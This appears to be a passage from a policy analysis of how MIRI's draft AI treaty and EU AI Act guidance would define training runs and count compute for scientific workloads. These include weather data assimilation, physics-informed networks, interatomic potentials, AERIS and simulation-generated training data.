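A treaty that covered all gradient-based optimisation would ban the slow method but allow the fast one, although both give the same answer. It would penalise scientists for their choice of solver, which does not affect whether the result is dangerous.

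A definition based on what the calculation produces would be better, but the tsunami project complicates that too. Most inverse problems produce a description of one event or place, while training produces a tool that works on new inputs. Henneking and colleagues also calculated a table of about 2.2 billion numbers that converts 252,000 sensor readings into 8,820 forecasts of wave height. The table would work for any future earthquake in the region without a supercomputer.

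Mathematically, that table is the same as one very simple layer of a neural network. The team derived its entries from the physics. If they had instead fitted the entries to thousands of simulated earthquakes, they would have trained a surrogate model, and the fitting would probably count as a training run under MIRI's draft. They could not have done this in practice, because each simulation would have taken about an hour on 512 chips.

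### What the neural-network wording protects

MIRI's actual definition avoids most of these problems because it concerns the specification of how information travels through a neural network. Ordinary 4D-Var, seismic imaging and the tsunami inversion estimate physical quantities, such as the air temperature over Paris or the speed of a patch of seafloor, so they fall outside the definition however many operations they use.

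But the draft does not define "neural network". A convolutional layer, a common component of image-recognition networks, multiplies neighbouring values by fixed numbers and adds the results, as each step of the heat simulation does. A geologist who inferred how well each piece of rock conducts heat would be adjusting those multipliers, and a hostile lawyer could call them the weights of a network. A court would probably reject that argument, because nobody in either field uses the term that way. The opposite argument is more worrying, because a company could describe its network as a stepped equation with unknown coefficients and be mathematically correct.

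### Weather models with a network inside

The harder cases are scientific programs that contain a real neural network. ECMWF's researchers have spent several years adding one to 4D-Var to correct errors in their physical model. *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022) describes a way to estimate the network's weights together with the state of the atmosphere. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024) applies this approach to ECMWF's forecasting system.

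Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, set out the combined problem in one formula. Its unknowns are the starting state x and the network's weights p:

J(p, x) = distance of x from the previous forecast + distance of p from the previous weights + distance of the resulting forecast from the observations

The calculation is ordinary data assimilation if the network's weights, p, are fixed, and neural network training if the state of the atmosphere, x, is fixed. The researchers tried adjusting both together, and also adjusting only the network's 1,214,876 weights while holding the atmosphere fixed.

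The researchers first trained the network on past corrections to ECMWF's forecasts, which reduced errors by up to about 4 per cent. They then continued training it inside 4D-Var, running the physical model as part of the process, on ten months of observations from 2024. In one configuration, errors fell by more than 10 per cent during that period, but the improvement disappeared when the network was tested on 2025. The researchers then processed time windows in random order and averaged the updates from several at once, as is standard in machine learning, and this improved the 2025 forecasts consistently.

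| Calculation | Numbers the program adjusts | Gradient-based optimisation? | Training run under MIRI's draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4D-Var | About 180 million atmospheric values | Yes | No |
| Tsunami inversion, usual method | 1.015 billion seafloor speeds | Yes | No |
| Tsunami inversion, direct method | 1.015 billion seafloor speeds | No | No |
| 4D-Var with a built-in network | Atmospheric values and 1.2 million weights | Yes | Yes |
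| 4D-Var with the atmosphere fixed | 1.2 million weights | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion weights | Yes | Yes |

The draft covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters, even if its main purpose is something else. Adding a small network to a weather analysis would therefore make the whole job count as a training run, even though the atmospheric values usually far outnumber the weights. If a weather service updated the network with every analysis, each update would continue from the last, so the operation count would keep growing for as long as the service used the system.

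An exemption for data assimilation would fix this problem but create a serious loophole. Farchi and colleagues point out that their training methods do not depend on the form of the correction and could train a model with no physics in it. A company could use the same formula for a language model, with text in place of weather observations and the model's weights as the only unknowns. It could truthfully describe its training as a form of data assimilation.

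### Learning systems without a neural network

The parenthesis protects science, but it also excludes some systems that learn without needing weights in a neural network. A set of decision trees makes predictions through a long series of yes-or-no questions, and training chooses the questions. The simplest language models store a table of how often each word follows others. Evolutionary methods generate many versions of a program, keep those that score best and vary them again, and the result can be ordinary code.

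The draft's definition of AI covers all of them because it includes systems that "can learn from experience and improve performance". Scher and colleagues chose a broad definition because they feared that a ban limited to machine learning would encourage researchers to invent kinds of AI that technically fell outside it. But they applied this reasoning only to the term "AI". A training run must also optimise parameters, which the parenthesis ties to neural networks, so the broad definition of AI does not extend the definition of training to other methods.

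A lawyer might argue that the parenthesis only gives an example of what parameters are. Decision trees and evolved programs would then count, but ordinary weather forecasting might too. A forecasting system arguably performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable conditions", as the definition of AI puts it, and the initial state of the atmosphere is a parameter in Bannister's usage. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it should not cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers.

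The gap is probably smaller than it looks. A developer could not escape the definition by attaching a neural network to a huge table or a set of decision trees, because if any part of a process trains a network, the whole process counts as training. The same rule causes trouble for weather services. Scher and colleagues also expect rival approaches to AI to need far less computing than today's. One that needed only 10²⁰ operations would fall below every threshold in the treaty, however training was defined. The parenthesis matters only for a system that learns without a neural network and still needs an enormous amount of computing.

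The treaty would rely on its other provisions for such a system. Article I forbids anyone to develop superintelligence "by any means", and the treaty's restrictions on AI research could expand to new approaches. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the research limits, the operation thresholds and the permitted size of chip clusters for thirty days without waiting for American and Chinese approval, but could not change the definition of a training run.

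## Neural networks that solve or replace physical equations

Under MIRI's definition, a scientist who trains a neural network to do physics is doing a training run, just as an AI company is. Some networks solve a single equation. Others, called surrogate models, imitate a slow simulation to get its answers with less computing. Most take very little computing to train, but the largest would take more than 10²³ operations.

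### When training is the act of solving

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a network that scientists train until it satisfies a physical equation. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced the name and tried the idea on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which a smooth wave steepens into a shock:

∂u/∂t + u × ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) × ∂²u/∂x² = 0

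Here u is the fluid's speed at position x and time t. The fluid lies between x = −1 and x = 1, and its speed starts as −sin(πx) and stays at zero at both ends. A conventional solver would divide the line into cells and step them forward in time, as the heat simulation does.

A PINN takes t and x as inputs and returns a guess for u. Software can differentiate a neural network exactly, so it can work out the left-hand side of the equation for that guess. The result, f, is the residual, which is zero wherever the guess obeys the equation. Training reduces this loss:

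loss = average of f² at points inside the region + average of (guess − known value)² at points on the start and the edges

If scientists also have measurements from inside the region, they add a similar term for the mismatch with those.

A much simpler equation shows why reducing the loss solves the problem. Suppose du/dt = −u, with u = 1 at t = 0, and suppose the "network" has a single weight, w, and approximates u as 1 + wt. The residual, du/dt + u, is then w + 1 + wt, which equals w + 1 at t = 0 and 2w + 1 at t = 1. If the loss is the sum of the squares of these two values, it is smallest when w = −0.6. The network's output at t = 1 is then 0.4, close to the true value of 0.368, so choosing the weight and solving the equation are the same calculation. A network with more weights could fit a curve instead of a straight line and get closer.

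For Burgers' equation, Raissi and colleagues used a nine-layer network with 20 neurons in each hidden layer and 3,021 parameters. They checked the residual at 10,000 points and the starting and edge values at 100. The trained network's error was about 0.07 per cent of the size of the solution. Training took about a minute on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card. Even at the card's peak speed, that is fewer than 10¹⁵ operations, less than a ten-millionth of the lowest threshold in the draft treaty.

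The network received no solution values from inside the region. The 100 known values were the starting and boundary conditions, which any solver needs. The finished network describes one wave, and a different starting shape would require retraining. In that respect it is more like the output of a simulation than a language model.

MIRI's draft would probably still count the minute of work as a training run, because a gradient-based method adjusted the weights of a neural network. A conventional solver that produced the same curve would fall outside the definition. The draft defines AI so broadly that a laboratory could hardly rely on the argument that a network holding one solution is not "an AI". The EU and state laws would not cover the network because it can do only one thing.

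PINNs can also estimate unknown physical quantities. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017) treats the two coefficients of Burgers' equation as unknown, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights until the network fits both the equation and scattered measurements. The method recovered the coefficients accurately even with 1 per cent noise added to the data. This is an inverse problem like those in weather forecasting and seismology, but with a network in place of the simulation. MIRI's definition excludes the adjoint method but would cover a geophysicist who switched from it to a PINN.

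PINNs are unlikely to reach any threshold soon, because they are a poor way to solve most equations. Training is not guaranteed to find the solution. When Raissi and colleagues reduced the edge values from 100 to 20 and the interior points to 7,000, the error exceeded 100 per cent. They also warn that the number of interior points could become a severe bottleneck in problems with many dimensions. McGreivy and Hakim report in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) that PINNs are orders of magnitude slower than standard methods when the equation and starting conditions are known.

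But the FeMoco calculation also represents a single physical system with a neural network, and it could pass 10²⁴ operations in about a week. A regulator therefore can't assume that all such networks will use little compute.

### Neural operators

A neural operator learns a rule for a whole family of problems, whereas a PINN gives one solution. For example, engineers might want to know the water pressure throughout a block of rock, given a map of how easily water passes through each part. They could run a conventional solver on 1,000 maps and train a network to reproduce the resulting pressure fields. The network can then estimate the pressure for a new map without solving the equation.

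The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator. Each of its layers works as follows:

1. It breaks the input map into waves of different lengths.
2. It multiplies the strengths of the longer waves by learned weights and discards the shortest waves.
3. It turns the waves back into a map, adds a weighted copy of the layer's input, and applies a simple non-linear function to every point.

The weights belong to waves rather than to grid cells, so the same network can run on a coarse grid or a fine one.

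Neural networks that solve or replace physical equations are small compared with language models. The surrogate networks in *Application of PDE emulators for a multi-material, multi-physics simulation problem* (2026), which predict the next time step of a simulation from the current one, have 11 million and 64 million parameters. According to *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (2025), a typical surrogate works only in the conditions it was trained for and quickly loses accuracy when the boundaries, scales or governing physics change.

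Several groups are trying to overcome this by training one network on many kinds of physics and then adapting it. The POSEIDON family of such models ranges from 21 million to 629 million parameters. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) describes adapting the smallest version to new equations. One method used the equation's residual as the loss, as a PINN does, and needed no solved examples. The adaptation took about an hour or less on one Nvidia H200, or at most 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Because the same network can learn from both simulation output and equations, a law that treated PINNs and surrogates differently would be hard to apply.

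### Learned forces between atoms

Surrogates for chemistry have grown much larger. To simulate a material atom by atom, a program needs the force on every atom at every step. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates these forces from the behaviour of the electrons, but doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take about eight times as long. A learned interatomic potential is a network that estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms directly, and its running time only doubles when the number of atoms doubles.

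Its developers start from a large collection of atomic arrangements with energies and forces from DFT. The network represents atoms as points and links each one to its neighbours within a few atomic widths. It predicts the total energy, E, and the force on an atom is then:

force = −(change in E ÷ change in the atom's position)

A training step therefore needs more than the usual forward and backward pass. The program calculates the energy, works backwards to get the forces, compares both with the DFT values, and then works backwards through the force calculation as well to find how each weight affected the error.

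Training a potential for a single substance takes little compute. In the speed tests in *ILMlip* (2026), ten passes through a million atoms of sodium chloride took 15 to 75 seconds on one Nvidia B200, depending on the size of the network. Even if the chip ran at its 16-bit peak the whole time, that is fewer than 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A universal potential, which covers most of the periodic table, takes far more compute to train. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of potentials that Meta trained on 459 million arrangements of molecules, crystals, catalysts and porous materials, and estimates a training budget of roughly 10²² operations. The rule of six doesn't work here because the network reuses its parameters for every link between neighbouring atoms. Wood and colleagues count about 270 operations per parameter per atom.

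An inspector would also get the wrong answer from chip records. The first stage of training the version with the most active parameters used 128 H100 chips for 25 days. If the inspector assumed the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, as for a language model, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10²³ operations, several times the stated budget. This is probably because networks of this kind use the chips much less efficiently.

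*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called MatRIS-MoE. The largest version has 11.5 billion parameters and ran at up to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on LineShine. It needed about 3 × 10²¹ operations to process 30 million arrangements, so one pass through the full set of 473 million would take about 4.7 × 10²², and three passes would exceed 10²³. But the researchers used this version only for speed tests, and the only version they trained fully has 1.09 billion parameters.

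Zhou and colleagues did the arithmetic in 32 bits because they consider shorter formats too inaccurate for stable simulations of atoms. Wood and colleagues found that training entirely in a 16-bit format worsened accuracy by as much as 20 to 50 per cent, but that a short final stage in 32 bits recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. An inspector who identified training by its low-precision arithmetic would therefore recognise most of Meta's run but miss the one on LineShine. Under the draft treaty's conversion rule, each 32-bit operation would count double, which brings the total for a single pass of the largest MatRIS-MoE to 9.4 × 10²².

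After training, chemists put the network inside an ordinary simulation, which moves the atoms according to Newton's laws. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) lists some of the largest simulations, including one of 20 billion carbon atoms that ran at 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on the Summit supercomputer. At that speed, a simulation would pass 10²² operations in a little over two days. None of those operations would count as training, because the weights stay fixed. Yet many of these programs run a backward pass at every step to calculate the forces, so a neural network running backward passes on thousands of chips may not be in training.

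### A weather model above 10²³ operations

The largest of these examples by operation count is AERIS, a weather model from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It was trained on 1979 to 2018 data from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Given the state of the atmosphere, it predicts temperature, wind, pressure, humidity and a few other variables some hours ahead, then repeats the process to forecast further.

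Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *AERIS*, report that a version with 40 billion parameters sustained 10.21 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 10,080 of Aurora's nodes. They estimate that full training would take about 15 hours at that pace:

(1.021 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s) × 54,000 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

This is nearly twice what Frontier-E used in eight days. AERIS is so much faster because it does most of its arithmetic as large 16-bit matrix multiplications, which suit the chips.

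| Training run | Parameters | Operations | Relative to 10²³ | Relative to 10²⁵ | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINN for Burgers' equation | 3,021 | Under 10¹⁵ | Over 100 million times below | Over 10 billion times below | Training, but too small to need approval |
| Adapting the smallest POSEIDON | 21 million | Under 4 × 10¹⁸ | Over 25,000 times below | Over 2.5 million times below | Training, but too small to need approval |
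| UMA | Up to 1.4 billion | About 10²² | 10 times below | 1,000 times below | At the approval threshold |
| Largest MatRIS-MoE, one pass | 11.5 billion | 4.7 × 10²² | About half | 210 times below | Needs approval |
| AERIS, full training at 40 billion parameters | 40 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5.5 times above | 18 times below | Needs approval |

These totals leave out the simulations that produced the training data. None of the runs comes near the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The models also don't meet the EU's criterion for a general-purpose model, and AERIS closely matches the Commission's example of a weather model that is out of scope.

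The draft treaty is the only text that would affect these networks. It would subject AERIS to the same approval and inspection as a language model of equal size, and would ban a version that used twice as many operations. Existing hardware is fast enough to train such a version. At the speed it reached with AERIS, the Aurora supercomputer would pass 10²⁴ operations in 27 hours and 10²⁵ in eleven days.

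### How much computing surrogates save

How much a cap on such training would harm science depends on how useful the surrogates are. Developers often report that a network is hundreds or thousands of times as fast as the solver it replaces. McGreivy and Hakim examined these claims for equations that describe fluids. They found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, and judged that 60 of them (79 per cent) had made an unfair comparison.

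One common mistake was to compare a rough answer from the network with a very precise answer from the solver. A solver can also give a rough answer quickly by using a coarser grid, so a fair test compares the two at equal accuracy or equal running time. Another common mistake was to compare the network with a slow conventional method when much faster ones exist.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons in ten articles with better solvers, and the solver outperformed the network in seven. One network's apparent speed advantage over the conventional method fell from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of seven. Another network, which had seemed 24 times faster, turned out to be ten times slower. They also found signs that researchers rarely publish failures. Among 232 abstracts in the field that mentioned results, 220 reported only good ones and none reported only bad ones.

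Supporters of surrogates can reply that speed on a single problem is the wrong measure, because people train a network once and use it many times. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) tests whether a network needs less computation than a well-chosen solver at the same accuracy when the computation for data and training is treated as negligible, as it would be if spread over unlimited uses.

*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) measured how many times a neural network that models water flowing through rock must be used before it saves computing overall, including its training. A Fourier neural operator trained on 1,000 solutions reached that point after about 30,000 uses on a 64-by-64 grid and about 900,000 on a 512-by-512 grid. The finer grid required more uses because the network took more computing to run, but its error depended on its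 training data, and a conventional solver could match that error on a coarse grid. Training another design took as much computing as 5.7 million conventional solutions, so it never saved computing in the conditions tested.

The case for surrogates is much stronger in chemistry and weather, which McGreivy and Hakim excluded from their review. Zhou and colleagues report that MatRIS-MoE is about a hundred times as fast as DFT. A simulation can call a potential millions of times, so a surrogate can save compute overall even if training it takes a very large amount. If each of UMA's 459 million training examples took one DFT calculation, about 460 simulations of a million steps each would call the model as many times. Meta released UMA for anyone to use. In weather, Hatanpää and colleagues found AERIS more accurate than ECMWF's conventional ensemble forecast, and learned models generally produce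 a forecast in seconds, while physical models take hours.

Speed per step can overstate how efficient some potentials are in practice. *UniFFBench* (2025) compared several universal potentials and found that the slowest took about four times as long per step as the fastest. Some of the simulations broke down before finishing, and after accounting for these failures, the gap in practical efficiency grew to more than 53-fold.

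A strict cap would therefore do real harm to weather forecasting and chemistry, and probably much less to research on fluid solvers. A laboratory that could not get approval to train a surrogate could also go back to the slower simulation, which might use more computing in total without counting towards any threshold.

### The European Commission's exclusion for physics

The European Commission has said in guidance that some machine learning in physics is not AI. Its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which requires that an AI system infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. These guidelines are separate from those on general-purpose models described earlier.

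Paragraph 42 excludes systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, including some that use machine learning. Paragraph 43 extends this exclusion to systems that use machine learning to speed up traditional physics simulations, or to estimate parameters that scientists then feed into established physical models. Its example is a weather forecast in which a network approximates turbulence or the behaviour of droplets in clouds. Paragraph 44 gives a similar example about managing satellite bandwidth.

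The Commission accepts that these systems can infer, but excludes them because they "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". It suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this. Paragraph 45 gives the further reason that any automatic adjustment in such a system improves its computing performance without changing how it makes decisions.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticised this reasoning when the Commission published the first version of its guidelines in February 2025. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that, under recital 12 of the Act, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables any one of learning, reasoning or modelling, so a system that can infer cannot count as basic data processing. ICCL also calls it bizarre to appeal to how long a method has been used,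 since a method's age has no bearing on whether it is AI. The Commission kept the disputed passages in its final text of July 2025.

ICCL has the stronger argument. The guidelines even contradict themselves, because paragraph 46 describes basic data processing as following fixed human instructions without machine learning, while paragraph 43 is about systems that use machine learning. The law blog Data Protection Report also finds no clear logic behind the examples, but suggests the guidelines may favour old methods because the Act targets new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. That could justify leaving out linear regression, but it hardly justifies leaving out neural networks that imitate clouds, which are fairly new. Paragraph 45 gives a more sensible reason, since a faster cloud calculation makes no decisions about anyone.

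The exclusion fits some of the scientific networks better than others. A learned potential inside a conventional simulation of atoms is close to the Commission's cloud example. ECMWF's small network for correcting its physical model probably qualifies too, as does a PINN that estimates a coefficient for a standard model. A PINN that solves Burgers' equation is a doubtful case, because it replaces the conventional solver and is usually slower. AERIS fits least well because it contains no traditional simulation to accelerate. The Commission could well regard it as an AI system, although the Act imposes no duties for most such systems.

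The phrase "improve computational performance" would also be hard to apply strictly. If 60 of 76 published speed-up claims rested on unfair comparisons, officials could not rely on a developer's claim that a network made a simulation faster. They would need to compare the network with a good conventional solver at the same accuracy, which even specialists often fail to do.

These guidelines, like those on general-purpose models, are not binding, and they contain no operation count. They do not cover general-purpose models, so a company could not escape the rules on those models by describing a chatbot as a tool for faster simulations.

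A compute cap that borrowed paragraph 43 without a separate rule for general-purpose models would have the same kind of loophole as an exemption for data assimilation. A company could train a large language model on physics papers and simulation code and truthfully say that engineers would use it to speed up their simulations.

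## Counting operations when simulation feeds training

The training totals for UMA and the other scientific networks leave out the simulations that produced their training data, although the simulations may take more computing than the training. A regulator therefore has to decide whether a simulation's operations count as training compute when a network learns from the results. The decision can change a project's total by a factor of hundreds. Scientists combine simulation and training in several ways, and the case for counting the simulation is much stronger in some than in others.

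### Simulations that write a dataset

In the simplest arrangement, the simulation finishes before the training starts. A conventional solver computes and saves results for a range of cases, and scientists remove the failed or duplicate ones. They or others then train a surrogate on the rest, perhaps years later and on another machine.

Open Molecules 2025, which Meta published for training chemistry networks, is one of the largest datasets of this kind. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million density functional theory calculations, which took billions of core-hours (one processor core working for one hour). If each core sustained 10¹⁰ operations a second, a plausible rate for such calculations, every billion core-hours would come to 3.6 × 10²² operations. Two billion core-hours would be about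 seven times UMA's training budget.

It is hard to say whose training those operations should count toward. Wood and colleagues trained UMA on the 75 million examples then available and on data from other sources, and planned to retrain the released models on the full set. Other groups can train on the same data without repeating the calculations.

### Training inside a solver

Scientists can also put the network inside the simulation and train it there. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, did this with NeuralGCM, a Google model of the atmosphere. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale movement of air from known equations. A neural network supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and other processes that are too small for the grid. One round of training works like this:

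1. The program loads the state of the atmosphere at some past moment.
2. The network looks at each vertical column of air and estimates how the small-scale processes are changing it.
3. The solver moves the atmosphere forward in steps of a few minutes, adding the network's estimate each time. The network makes a new estimate about every half hour of simulated time.
4. After some hours or days of simulated weather, the program compares the forecast with what actually happened.
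5. A backward pass carries the error back through every solver step to the network's weights, and the program updates them.

In earlier hybrid models, researchers usually trained the network separately, then inserted it into the solver. Such models often became unstable because the network had never been trained on inputs affected by its own errors. NeuralGCM's training started with six-hour forecasts and gradually moved to longer ones.

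An earlier version of the paper, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), gives enough detail to approximate the solver's share of the computation. The finest version of NeuralGCM uses steps of 3.75 minutes, so the solver takes eight steps for each half-hourly estimate. One estimate takes about 1.5 times as much computation as one solver step. The solver's share is therefore 8 ÷ (8 + 1.5), or about 84 per cent, if the backward pass divides in the same proportion. By the end of training, each forecast covered 60 hours, or 960 solver steps and 120 estimates.

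Training took three weeks on 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips. At their peak speed of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the chips would have performed 1.3 × 10²³ operations in that time, but the true figure must be lower. If they averaged 20 per cent of peak, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²², above the draft treaty's threshold for approval. The network's own share would be about 4 × 10²¹, below the threshold.

All the operations in a run like this should count, though a developer might argue that only the network's share is training. The program could not have calculated the gradient without the solver, and the solver's work also made the network better. When Kochkov and colleagues trained a coarser version on forecasts of no more than 12 hours, it was less accurate and much less stable. With one-hour forecasts, it became unstable within a few days of simulated time.

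### Learning by trial and error in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from the results of its own actions. Suppose engineers want a network to control the flaps on an aircraft wing. The network takes the simulated air pressure as input and chooses a flap position, and a solver calculates how the air responds. The program scores the result, for example by how much the drag fell. After many actions, the program adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring choices more likely, then repeats the process.

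The solver can do almost all the arithmetic. In a hypothetical case, the network has a million parameters, so choosing an action takes about 2 × 10⁶ operations and training on that action takes about 6 × 10⁶. If the airflow calculation between actions takes 10¹² operations, ten billion actions would need about 10²² operations, of which the network would account for less than 10¹⁷. A simulator that treats a robot as a few rigid parts needs far fewer operations, so the network's share could be much larger.

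The closest case with published figures is AlphaGo Zero, where the search for each move took nearly all the operations. Erben and colleagues would count the search because it used the network as it was at that point in training, and the resulting positions would be much less useful for training a different network. The same reasoning applies to the wing, because a recording of the airflow around badly chosen flap positions is of little use to a network that no longer chooses them.

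### One project, two totals

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory uses 2 × 10²³ operations to simulate combustion in engines, which would take about five and a half days at the speed of Frontier-E. It then trains a surrogate model on the saved results with 10²¹ operations, which sixteen H100 chips could do in under two days.

- Counting only the operations that update parameters gives 10²¹.
- Counting data generation as well gives 2 × 10²³ + 10²¹ = 2.01 × 10²³.

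| Threshold | Parameter updates only (10²¹) | With data generation (2.01 × 10²³) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²²: approval under MIRI's draft treaty | Below | Above |
| 10²³: draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model | Below | Above |
| 10²³: EU criterion for general-purpose models | Below | Above |
| 10²⁴: draft treaty's ban on training | Below | Below |
| 10²⁵: EU presumption of systemic risk | Below | Below |
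| 10²⁶: California, New York and Illinois | Below | Below |

The larger total is 201 times the smaller one. If the draft treaty counted data generation, the laboratory would need approval before training its surrogate. If the laboratory had started from an existing network instead of a new one, the treaty would forbid the work. The EU criterion would not cover the surrogate under either count, for the same reasons it does not cover the weather model in the Commission's example.

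Number formats could push the total higher. The draft treaty would probably count each 64-bit operation as four, so a 64-bit simulation would add 8 × 10²³ to the total. A simulation only a quarter larger would then put the project over the ban's threshold, even though the training had not changed.

The larger total is also a poor measure of what the network can do. In the heat simulation described earlier, halving the width of the cells multiplied the operations by 32. If the laboratory refined its combustion grid in the same way, it might get the same number of examples, only more accurate. The network could have the same number of parameters and the same training steps, yet its official total would be about 32 times as high.

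### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission uses both kinds of count in its guidelines on general-purpose models. For most models, the count includes only parameter updates, so the hypothetical laboratory would report 10²¹ operations. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the count includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission bases this broader count on recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists generating synthetic data (data produced by a computer program) among the activities to include.

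| Included in the broader count | Left out |
|---|---|
| Operations that update the model's parameters | Generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible |
| Generating synthetic data that are not publicly accessible | Failed experiments in data generation whose results the developer discards |
| Samples that the developer generated and then rejected | Tests that only measure what the model can do |
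| Training of earlier models whose weights went into this one | Training of helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from |

The Commission's example of the rule on rejected samples is a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The developer must count all 100, because finding the best ten required generating the rest. That seems fair, but rejected samples could be hard to distinguish from a failed experiment. If an engineer threw away a thousand simulations because of a mistake in the fuel chemistry, they would probably be a failed experiment, but if the engineer kept a hundred of them, all thousand might count.

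The guidelines do not mention physics simulators. They tell developers to count the "forward passes" that generated private synthetic data, and a forward pass normally means running a neural network. On a narrow reading, then, a combustion solver's operations do not count. But the general rule on capabilities suggests counting them, as a cautious developer would, because everything the network learns about combustion comes from those simulations.

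In practice, whether simulations count matters only for general-purpose models close to 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a company trained such a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and used another 3 × 10²⁴ on private robot simulations to produce some of the training data. If the simulations counted, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the company would have to notify the Commission. The Commission can now pursue such questions, and its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

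The exemption for public data is generous to open science, but it would also let the company bring its total back down to 8 × 10²⁴ by publishing its robot simulations, without changing the model. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This is a sensible reason for text that developers collect from the internet. It is much weaker for simulation output, which usually comes with a description of the program that made it, and it doesn't apply when the developer ran the simulation itself.

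### Objections to counting data generation

Erben and colleagues would go further than the Commission and leave out the computation used to generate most synthetic data, public or private. In doubtful cases, they suggest counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

By this test, NeuralGCM's solver counts on both grounds, and so does a simulator used for reinforcement learning. A finished dataset does not count, because other developers can use it too. Erben and colleagues compare making such a dataset to collecting text written by people. They also argue that a developer who generates data should not face a higher count than one who buys the same data. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation.

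The test gives a strange result for active learning, in which the network's current weaknesses determine which data the developer collects next. Chemists often build learned potentials this way. They train a network on a few thousand molecules, find the arrangements of atoms where its predictions are least certain, run quantum calculations on those and train again. Erben and colleagues list active learning among the processes to count. But the calculated forces would be just as correct, and nearly as useful, for any other network, so a rule that excludes reusable data should also exclude these calculations.

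The combustion project therefore has several possible totals:

| Counting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Commission's count for most models | 10²¹ |
| Commission's broader count, private data | 2.01 × 10²³ if solver runs count as data generation, otherwise 10²¹ |
| Commission's broader count, public data | 10²¹ |
| Erben and colleagues, simulations chosen in advance | 10²¹ |
| Erben and colleagues, network's weaknesses determine the next simulation | 2.01 × 10²³ |

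*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to drop the draft guidelines' requirement to track compute for synthetic data. It argues that developers rarely train on all of a synthetic dataset and cannot technically isolate the compute used to generate the part they train on. It also asks the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ operations.

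The Commission kept the requirement for private data. Its rule on rejected samples partly answers the objection, because a developer who must count everything generated does not need to know which samples were rejected. The objection is stronger for a company where many teams generate text for many purposes over several years than for a simulation campaign on a supercomputer, where the computing centre already records each project's node-hours. Those records would still need converting into operations, and such estimates can be far off, as Frontier-E showed.

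Erben and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. A developer may generate ten answers or a hundred to keep one, so we can't tell from a finished sample how much compute was used to produce it. For text, it is also unclear whether to count the compute used to train the model that wrote it. This second problem doesn't arise with a conventional solver, which isn't trained.

### Counting everything

Counting all data generation would retroactively turn ordinary simulations into training compute. X-SHiELD, for example, is a conventional model that simulates the atmosphere in enough detail to show individual storm systems. Kochkov and colleagues note that other researchers have used one of its runs as a target for training climate networks. X-SHiELD simulates 19 days of weather per day on 13,824 processor cores, so a simulated year takes about 6.4 million core-hours. At 10¹⁰ operations per second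 per core, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, too few to matter under any threshold.

The results of the Frontier-E simulation are available through OpenCosmo, and a student could train a small network on them with a desktop graphics card. If the simulation's 3 × 10²³ operations counted toward the training total, the student would need approval under the draft treaty. Neither the astrophysicists who ran the simulation nor an inspector who watched the entire run could have known that a student would later train a network on its results.

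Such a rule could also count the same operations many times. If ten laboratories each trained a surrogate on the combustion data, their totals would add up to 2.01 × 10²⁴, although they and the original team had done only 2.1 × 10²³ operations between them. Dividing the simulation's operations equally among the ten laboratories would avoid the repeated counting, but then each laboratory's total would change whenever another laboratory downloaded the data.

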